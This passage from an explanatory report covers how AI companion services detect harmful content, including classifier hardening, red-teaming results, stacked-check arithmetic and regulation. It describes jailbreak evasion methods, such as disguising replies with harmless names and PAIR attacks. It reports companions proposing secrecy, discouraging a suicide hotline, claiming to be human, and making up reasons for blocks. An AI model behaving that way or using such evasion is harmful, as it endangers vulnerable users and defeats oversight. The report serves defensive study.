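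Blocking a single reply was not enough in these cases. An operator could end the scene, withdraw the character from that user and send the conversation for review. The operator could also train its output check to flag replies in which the companion proposes secrecy or a move to another channel. An input check would do little to catch these proposals, since the companion can make them without the child asking.

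### What a block teaches the user

When a block is visible, users can change the message and try again, and if the new version passes, they learn something about what triggered the block. Word lists give the clearest feedback because a single entry is enough to block a message. A classifier's feedback is vaguer because its score depends on the whole message, but users can still work out roughly what it blocks through repeated tries.

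People learn what a filter blocks by trial and error, even when they have nothing to hide. Gao and colleagues quote a ChatGPT user who complained about having to redo a message ten times to find the words that triggered the filter. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, quotes another who asked whether the filter had become stricter that month, because scenes that used to pass no longer did.

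Users also share what they learn. Graphika found communities that kept their methods on text-sharing sites for newcomers to use, held contests for new characters and ranked models by how readily they produced explicit content. Operators should therefore assume that a gap one user finds will soon be widely known.

Making refusals less predictable would reveal less about the filter, but it would punish honest users and reward those who keep regenerating. Inconsistent verdicts were already a complaint about five of the six tools in the Chicago study. Silently replacing a forbidden reply, as AI Dungeon does, reveals much less and works well when the companion introduced the content, but it works badly when the user's message is the problem, because the user never learns that there is a rule.

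Without an explanation, honest users can't tell whether to reword a blocked message, appeal or drop the subject. Gao and colleagues describe a user who stopped using an image generator for fear of arbitrary warnings, and another who waited five months to recover an account. Only five of the 14 tools clearly described a way to appeal outside the courts, and most of those appeals covered account restrictions, not individual blocks. Users who asked the chatbot for the reason found that it made up an explanation, probably because a separate check had made the decision.

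Gao and colleagues recommend telling users at what stage a block occurred and which rule they may have broken. They also want companies to publish their full lists of banned words. In a University of Chicago article about the study, co-author Marshini Chetty says more transparency would let users satisfy their curiosity while minimising harm.

The first recommendation, naming the rule, is sound for companion services. Operators generally publish their content rules anyway, so this gives an evader little new information and tells an honest user most of what they want to know. Publishing the word list is harder to defend because it would also help evaders. Independent auditors could check the list for arbitrary or biased entries with less risk of that.

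After several blocks, the operator can also slow down repeated tries to limit how much a user learns about the checks. It should be careful about banning users over those blocks, since heavy users collect false flags. Gao and colleagues suggest adjustable filters for users with no history of malicious use or jailbreak attempts. If the British survey is representative, that condition could exclude a quarter of users, many of whom were only curious.

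The most damaging thing users can learn from a block on self-harm messages is that their message will be stopped if they are honest. A real child in the ParentsTogether test would have learned to use slang to hide the subject.

### How defenders harden a classifier

A classifier trained only on plainly worded violations will probably do badly on disguised ones. Developers therefore create variants of known violations to train on, for example by rewording or translating them, and keep the same label. They need to disguise harmless examples too, or the classifier may treat odd spelling and private slang as violations in themselves.

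*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic applied this idea to its Claude models. The developers wrote a "constitution", a document that sets out which content is harmful and which is permissible, and used it to generate large amounts of synthetic training text. They varied this text and added large pools of harmless material to keep false alarms down. When a new threat appears, they can revise the constitution and generate new examples.

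The next step is red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack the system so that developers can find its weaknesses before users do. Successful attacks can become training examples for the next version. Developers also need fresh attacks for testing, since a classifier may have memorised the old ones. Cunningham and colleagues ran one test on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work had never been used in training. CompanionGuard's weak results on real conversations show the need for testing on unfamiliar examples.

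Output checks add protection when a disguised prompt gets past the input checks. Anthropic's 2025 design used one classifier for prompts and another that examined replies without reference to the prompt. eSafety found that three companion services, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, did not check all relevant outputs.

#### From separate checks to a joint one

Testers eventually beat Anthropic's design by having the model disguise its replies, for example by using harmless names for dangerous chemicals. The output classifier could not interpret these replies because it did not see the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the prompt while the model is still writing. It needed 50 percent more computation than the two separate classifiers, so they looked for ways to reduce this.

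Their first saving was a two-stage system in which a small classifier screens everything and passes about 10 percent of traffic to a larger one. The small classifier can afford many false alarms because it only requests a second opinion. The production system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that scores the vectors the main model has already computed while writing. In one example from the paper, a probe needs roughly 20,000 times less computation per token than a small separate model. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, where the final score was

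z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Combining the two works well because they tend to make different mistakes.

Red-teaming participants had to find a single method that got detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Real traffic refused |
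|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The production system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Its gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If it were no more robust than the separate classifiers, chance would still produce a split at least this favourable to it about 15 percent of the time. The comparison is also less certain because the systems guarded different Claude models, and the testers' questions and payments changed during the testing.

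In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, no tester found a method that worked on all eight questions against the production system. Nobody in the paid programme found one against the two-stage system either, but expert attackers outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The 2025 system refused 0.38 percent of real traffic and added 23 percent to computing costs. The joint system refused 0.05 percent in a month-long trial that ended on January 1, 2026, in which it ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic. The joint design explains little of this fall, because the team's newer implementation of the separate classifiers refused only 0.073 percent.

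#### What carries over to companion chat

All these tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Ordinary users rarely discuss such topics, which makes a low refusal rate much easier to achieve. Companion users often talk about sex, violence and death, and the same methods would almost certainly produce more false alarms in their conversations.

Disguising a request can also make the answer worse, which matters more to someone seeking weapons instructions than to a companion user. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the testers' disguises to a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. An error can ruin weapons instructions, but a forbidden love scene loses very little when written in code words, so companion operators can't count on disguise to spoil the result.

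The definition of success also differs, because Anthropic was mainly looking for methods that work across many questions, whereas one bad reply from a companion can harm a child or a suicidal user. A companion operator would therefore have to count single failures, and would need its own test set to do so.

The joint check is probably the most useful part to borrow, since judging a reply together with the message it answers also worked better in the Replika tests. A first stage that takes little compute would suit services with millions of long chats. The linear probe is harder to adopt because it needs the main model's internal vectors, which a small service that rents its model from another company usually can't access.

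## How companion services combine word lists, classifiers and output checks

Companion services can arrange their checks in stages, much as Anthropic did, starting with a word list and ending with an output check.

### From the fastest check to the slowest

The word list runs first and contains strings with almost no innocent use, so any match blocks the message. Messages without a match go to a classifier with two thresholds. The classifier passes messages that score very low, blocks those that score very high, and sends the rest to an LLM judge. The judge is slower, but it can also read the character definition and the recent chat. If the message passes, the companion writes a reply, which goes through an output check.

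Suppose a user writes "I'll be gone by morning." The message contains no listed words, and the classifier gives it a middling score. The judge then finds either that the user is playing a sailor whose ship leaves at dawn, or that the user gave away a cat yesterday. In the second case, the service can show a crisis line, and the output check can stop the companion from simply wishing the user a good journey.

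Running the classifier first and the judge only when needed keeps the average delay short. If the classifier takes 20 milliseconds, the judge takes 2 seconds and 5 percent of messages need the judge, the average delay is 120 milliseconds (20 + 0.05 × 2,000). But if the classifier gives a suicidal message a very low score, the message never reaches the judge, so the judge can't correct the error.

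### The arithmetic of two checks

An operator with two checks has to decide what to do when they disagree. Let r₁ and r₂ be their recalls and f₁ and f₂ their false positive rates. If the operator flags a message when either check fires, and the checks make their mistakes independently, then

recall = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

false positive rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

If the operator flags a message only when both fire, then

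recall = r₁ × r₂

false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

The "either" rule applies when each check can block a message on its own. The "both" rule applies when the first check only selects messages for the second, as in the telehealth system of Swaminathan and colleagues. The table uses invented rates for a million messages, of which 10,000 break the rules.

| | Recall | False positive rate | Violations caught | False flags | Precision |
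|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list alone | 50% | 2% | 5,000 | 19,800 | 20% |
| Classifier alone | 80% | 5% | 8,000 | 49,500 | 14% |
| Either fires | 90% | 6.9% | 9,000 | 68,310 | 12% |
| Both fire | 40% | 0.1% | 4,000 | 990 | 80% |

The "either" rule catches the most violations but also raises the most false alarms. The "both" rule removes nearly all the false alarms but misses most violations.

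These results are better than real checks would achieve, because two checks tend to make mistakes on the same messages. Suppose half the violations use plain words and half only imply their meaning. The list catches 90 percent of the plain ones and 10 percent of the implied ones, while the classifier catches 98 and 62 percent. Their overall recalls are still 50 and 80 percent. Some harmless messages are also harder to classify than others. Suppose a tenth of them are dark fiction. The list flags 11 percent of the dark fiction and 1 percent of the rest, while the classifier flags 32 and 2 percent. The overall false positive rates are still 2 and 5 percent, but the combined results change.

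| | Independent mistakes | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Either fires: recall | 90% | 82.8% |
| Either fires: false flags | 68,310 | 65,637 |
| Both fire: recall | 40% | 47.2% |
| Both fire: false flags | 990 | 3,663 |
| Both fire: precision | 80% | 56% |

When the word list and the classifier miss many of the same messages, adding the list to the classifier raises recall by less than 3 points instead of 10. If a message is flagged only when both checks flag it, false flags nearly quadruple because both checks wrongly flag the same pirate stories.

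An operator can't work out the size of this effect from the separate error rates. If one check has a recall of 50 percent and the other 80 percent, the "either" rule could catch between 80 and 100 percent of violations, and the "both" rule between 30 and 50 percent. To find the actual figures, the operator has to run both checks on the same labelled messages and count how often both fail on the same message.

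Checks with different inputs are less likely to fail together. If a word list and a classifier both receive only the latest message, both will miss that "Yes, tonight" answers a question about suicide. An output check helps partly because it examines different text, but no other check backs it up when the companion introduces the harm.

### Stacked checks on an eating-disorder chatbot

In May 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association suspended its chatbot Tessa, which had recommended calorie deficits and weekly weigh-ins to people seeking help. In *Preventing Another Tessa*, Reddy and Reddy (2025) tested which checks could have stopped such advice. They had GPT-4o mini write 50 harmful prompts and 50 safe ones, and used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, as the chatbot.

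| Safeguard | Harmful prompts blocked (of 50) | Time (no safeguard = 1) | Tokens (no safeguard = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Safety rules in the system prompt | 11 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Keyword filter on the prompt | 26 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| LLM judge on the prompt | 50 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| LLM judge on the reply | 50 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| All four together | 50 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Reply and verdict in one call | 50 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

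In the last design, the chatbot writes its answer and then a verdict on it. The program discards the answer if the verdict is "unsafe" or if it can't read the verdict, which engineers call failing closed.

The keyword filter missed nearly half of the harmful prompts, many of which used euphemisms or indirect wording. The judges' perfect scores are less convincing, partly because the paper's text gives 47 rather than 50 for the judge on the prompt. More importantly, a filter that blocked everything would also score 50, and Reddy and Reddy did not publish their counts of the safe prompts each design flagged. The test also can't show whether stacking helps on harder prompts, since a single judge already reached the maximum.

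The same small model also wrote the replies and judged them. Reddy and Reddy recommend using a different model family as the judge, so that the two models are less likely to fail on the same text. This is especially relevant to companions because, in the single-call design, the model would have to play a manipulative boyfriend and decide in the same output that the boyfriend had gone too far.

### EGS, a hybrid built for schools

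The educational framework *EGS*, from November 2026, has a more complete sequence of checks. Its developers started with about 20,000 harmful terms and gave each one a score based on the odds ratio, which compares how strongly a term is associated with unsafe and safe text:

S(w) = [(U₁ + α) / (U₀ + α)] / [(H₁ + α) / (H₀ + α)]

U₁ is the number of unsafe examples that contain the term w, and U₀ is the number that don't. H₁ and H₀ are the same counts for safe examples, and α is usually 1.

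In a sample of 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe examples, "suicide tutorial" would score about 32 if it appeared in 59 unsafe examples and one safe one. "Kill" would score only 2.1 if it appeared in 120 unsafe and 60 safe examples, although it would be in twice as many unsafe texts. The constant α prevents rare terms from dominating the ranking. For example, it reduces the score of a term found once in unsafe text and never in safe text from infinity to about 2.

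The developers found that treating the top 5 percent of terms as severe gave the best F1. Experts then removed misleading terms and added missing ones, leaving 350 terms. The review was necessary because phrases such as "hate speech" and "having sex" can score high even though students ask about them for civics and health classes.

The keyword filter immediately blocks any question that contains a severe term. If a question gets through but the DeBERTa classifier's result is uncertain, a small language model assigns the question to one of seven risk categories, such as bullying or mental illness, or to a safe default. Each category has its own instructions for the chatbot. A second DeBERTa classifier then checks the reply in blocks of 512 tokens and stops the chatbot if it classifies any block as unsafe.

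Most companion replies would fit in one block. But the developers acknowledge that this check can miss harm that depends on wider context.

#### What each part contributed

The developers switched on one module at a time and compared the results with the full system, which did best. Checking users' questions helped most on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot queries, but was weaker against PAIR, an automated attack in which one model keeps rewriting a harmful request until another answers it. The category-specific instructions gave the main protection against PAIR, and the output check helped on both tests.

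The experiment treats the word list and the first classifier as a single module, so it can't show what each contributes separately. It also can't show how much worse the full system would perform if one module were removed, since the others might catch the same cases.

Together, the modules reduced the success rate of PAIR attacks on Qwen2.5-72B from 74.25 to 6.23 percent. Some evidence also suggests that the framework and the chatbots behind it make different mistakes. On the developers' own test set, *EGS* alone had an F1 of 0.852 and GPT-5.4 alone had 0.738, but together they reached 0.919.

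When a judge sorted replies to harmful prompts by type of refusal, only 2.13 percent failed to refuse, but a stricter scoring method gave 35.6 percent of replies the worst possible score. The stricter method gives a high risk score to any convincing, specific reply that isn't a clear refusal, so it may have penalised detailed but safe advice. A companion that responds warmly to a risky message could score badly for the same reason.

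#### Why it would not suit companions as it is

The developers built *EGS* for schoolchildren's questions, and its standards would ruin many harmless chats between adults and companions. When a user asked for urban horror stories, a chatbot using *EGS* warned that such stories could cause anxiety or disturb sleep, and suggested talking to a trusted person if the user felt down. The developers' examples of unsafe prompts include a request for a very scary ghost story.

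The odds-ratio method would be easier to reuse than the finished list. An operator could calculate the scores from its own labelled chats, where "kill" would probably score lower because it appears in many harmless adventures.

### What four companies told eSafety

eSafety asked Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi which checks they used from July to September 2025. It did not test their answers. The percentages below are shares of each company's models, which include image and video models as well as text models.

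| Service | Users' messages | Companions' replies |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Classifiers on all models, with blocklists on those outside the under-18 service | Classifiers on all relevant models |
| Chai | Classifiers on some models, nothing on 22% | A reward model on the models it hosted, nothing on one hosted by a partner |
| Chub AI | A blocklist for new child abuse material on 56% of models, nothing for self-harm or pornography | Nothing |
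| Nomi | Classifiers and blocklists on some models, nothing for self-harm or pornography on 50% | Tools on some models, including a word list for child abuse material |

(A reward model scores how good a reply is. Chai used one to keep forbidden content out of replies.)

The share of models checked can be very different from the share of conversations checked. Nomi's percentages are all consistent with a total of six models. Half of its models had no input checks for self-harm or pornography, including the one it developed itself. If that model wrote most of the chat, most messages went unchecked for both. The share of Nomi's models without an output check for self-harm is also unclear. It is 17 percent in the main text of eSafety's findings but 83 percent in the description of the accompanying chart.

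Chub AI had the weakest system. Its only check for new child abuse material in prompts, meaning material not in any database of known images, was a blocklist, which would miss an age that is only implied. For replies, Chub AI chose models it believed were less likely to produce adult content, but it had no way to check whether they did.

Character.AI had the broadest coverage, but it used a fixed list of terms to decide when to refer users to suicide or self-harm prevention resources. On the under-18 service, a classifier could also trigger this referral by flagging the companion's reply. A fixed list is consistent with the ParentsTogether test, in which plain words about self-harm brought up a helpline but a slang term did not.

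#### Intent instead of sentiment

None of the four companies used sentiment analysis, which eSafety defines as judging whether text is positive, negative or neutral. Chai said it avoided the method, calling it "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling". Instead, it used intent classification, which looks for the goal of a conversation. Nomi argued that a well-trained language model learns to detect distress without a separate check. Character.AI said it was developing a sentiment tool.

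Chai's argument is sound, since any tragedy is full of negative sentiment. eSafety correctly replies that a suitably fine-tuned model such as BERT can recognise intent and coded language, but this is what Chai calls intent classification. The argument doesn't establish whether Chai's classifier works. None of the four companies gave numerical error rates, so outsiders can't calculate a combined error rate for the checks on any of these services.

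### What follows a flag

| Action | Examples from July to September 2025 | Effect of a false flag |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Nomi told users to stop when they asked for forbidden images | The user loses one request |
| Substitute model | Chai had another model answer | The companion's voice changes |
| Support message | Character.AI directed users to help with self-harm and eating disorders | An unneeded message appears |
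| Warning | Character.AI showed a pop-up when it filtered a reply | The user feels accused |
| Suspension or ban | Nomi suspended users for seven days after repeated requests for child abuse material | The user loses the companion |
| Report to authorities | Chub AI reported child abuse images in prompts and deleted the account | An innocent user may face an investigation |

An operator can show a crisis line when either check flags a message. A suspension should require flags from both checks and a human decision, because requiring both checks still produced 3,663 false flags per million messages in the example with shared blind spots.

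Human review takes a lot of time, however. Reading the 8,383 messages flagged by the "both" rule in that example would take about 140 hours at one minute each. Character.AI reported 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors, for a service with about 20 million monthly users. Chai had the equivalent of 6.5 people working on safety, while Chub AI and Nomi had nobody assigned to it.

A substitute model can answer a message about self-harm with care while keeping the conversation open. Chai told eSafety that its substitute offered "resources and de-escalation", yet the regulator found that Chai did not direct users to help in the period it examined. Chai probably added the feature after that period, since eSafety lists redirecting harmful prompts among the changes companies had made or planned after receiving its questions.

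A support message can also fail if the companion argues against it. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls tests for Futurism in which a Character.AI character called "Angel to Dead" took offence when the testers wanted to seek human help, and discouraged them from contacting a suicide hotline. The operator therefore needs to check the companion's replies as well as show the message. Some of the suicide-themed characters the testers found claimed skill in "suicide prevention" in their profiles, so their public descriptions gave little warning.

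The companies responded unevenly to child sexual abuse material. Character.AI banned or suspended users when its companions produced new material in response to a prompt, but not when it detected the request alone. It told eSafety that it reported known material in prompts to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house, but it did not report new material there. Neither Chai nor Nomi said it reported anything to the authorities. eSafety considers Nomi's seven-day suspension inadequate for unlawful material.

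### Age checks and the sale of Character.AI

In 2025 all four services relied on app store ratings or the age users gave at sign-up. eSafety found that 2 percent of Australian children aged 10 to 17 had used a companion app meant for adults.

The companies changed their services after the regulator questioned them. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, then in early 2026 introduced age checks in Australia and ended chat there for users under 18. Chai stopped offering free access in Australia in March 2026. Requiring a subscription will keep out some children, but it doesn't establish anyone's age. Chub AI blocked all Australian users from 1 October 2025. Before that, Australian users who searched for some companions saw a notice that the law restricted the content, with the advice "Please use a VPN" as a way around the restriction.

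In October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating under court supervision. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) cites legal, regulatory and operational difficulties and says the platform will close if no suitable buyer appears. Earlier that year, the company settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide.

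According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction on 2 December with a bid of over $32 million for the platform, including its AI models. Disney won certain legal claims and a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. The court still has to approve both sales, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December. The service is still running.

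Character.AI's new owner has committed to maintaining the platform's safety standards, but it may not get the staff who ran the checks. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that Disney plans to hire most of the company's workforce. Classifiers need staff to retrain them and adjust their thresholds, especially if the new owner changes the main model.

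The buyer will receive adult users' accounts and chat histories, but not the accounts or data of users under 18. This protects only users the company knows are under 18, so a child who gave a false age at sign-up could have years of private conversations transferred. Attorneys general from 42 US states moved to block the sale over children's privacy. They put the number of American accounts at more than 21 million, including 2.1 million that belong to minors.

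### What the law requires

Neither California's SB 243 nor eSafety's summary of the Australian rules requires a particular detection method, so operators are free to choose between word lists, classifiers and other checks.

Most of Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes took effect on 9 March 2026. They require age checks on the features most likely to produce pornography or other harmful material, and extra protection for children on medium-risk services without such checks. Companies must also test their safeguards regularly and document the results. Separate standards require them to report known and new child sexual abuse material. Courts can impose penalties of up to A$49.5 million per breach, so relying on a poor word list is a considerable legal risk even though no rule forbids it.

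SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires operators to maintain a suicide and self-harm protocol and publish its details. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the companion is not human. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the companion from producing sexually explicit images for users they know are minors or telling those users to engage in sexual conduct. The law does not require operators to check users' ages.

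SB 243 comes closest to setting a technical standard where it requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", a phrase it doesn't define. An untested word list would be hard to defend under that wording, but an operator could argue that a tested one complies. The other California bill, which would define a crisis by its context rather than by keywords alone, would make that argument much harder.

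The annual referral counts due from July 2027 will be hard to interpret, because operators do not have to report how many referrals were correct or how many crises they missed. A service with an overly broad word list could report far more referrals than one with an accurate classifier. People harmed by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, and these lawsuits may produce better evidence than the reports.

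SB 243 also requires a clear notice that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, describes asking companions in November 2026 whether they were human. A time traveller character on Character.AI said she was human, a Nomi companion said it definitely thought it was, and Inflection's Pi said it was an AI. The answers don't prove a breach, because a notice elsewhere on the screen may be enough. The usual word lists and harm categories would let such answers through, so an operator that wants to prevent them needs a separate output check.

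Another California law, enacted in September 2026, will set time limits for minors who use chatbots and require safety plans, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Operators will also have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and could be liable if they fail to act. Lecher doesn't mention a required detection method. The duty to alert parents makes detection errors more serious, since a missed threat could lead to a death and a false alarm could expose a teenager's private writing to a parent.
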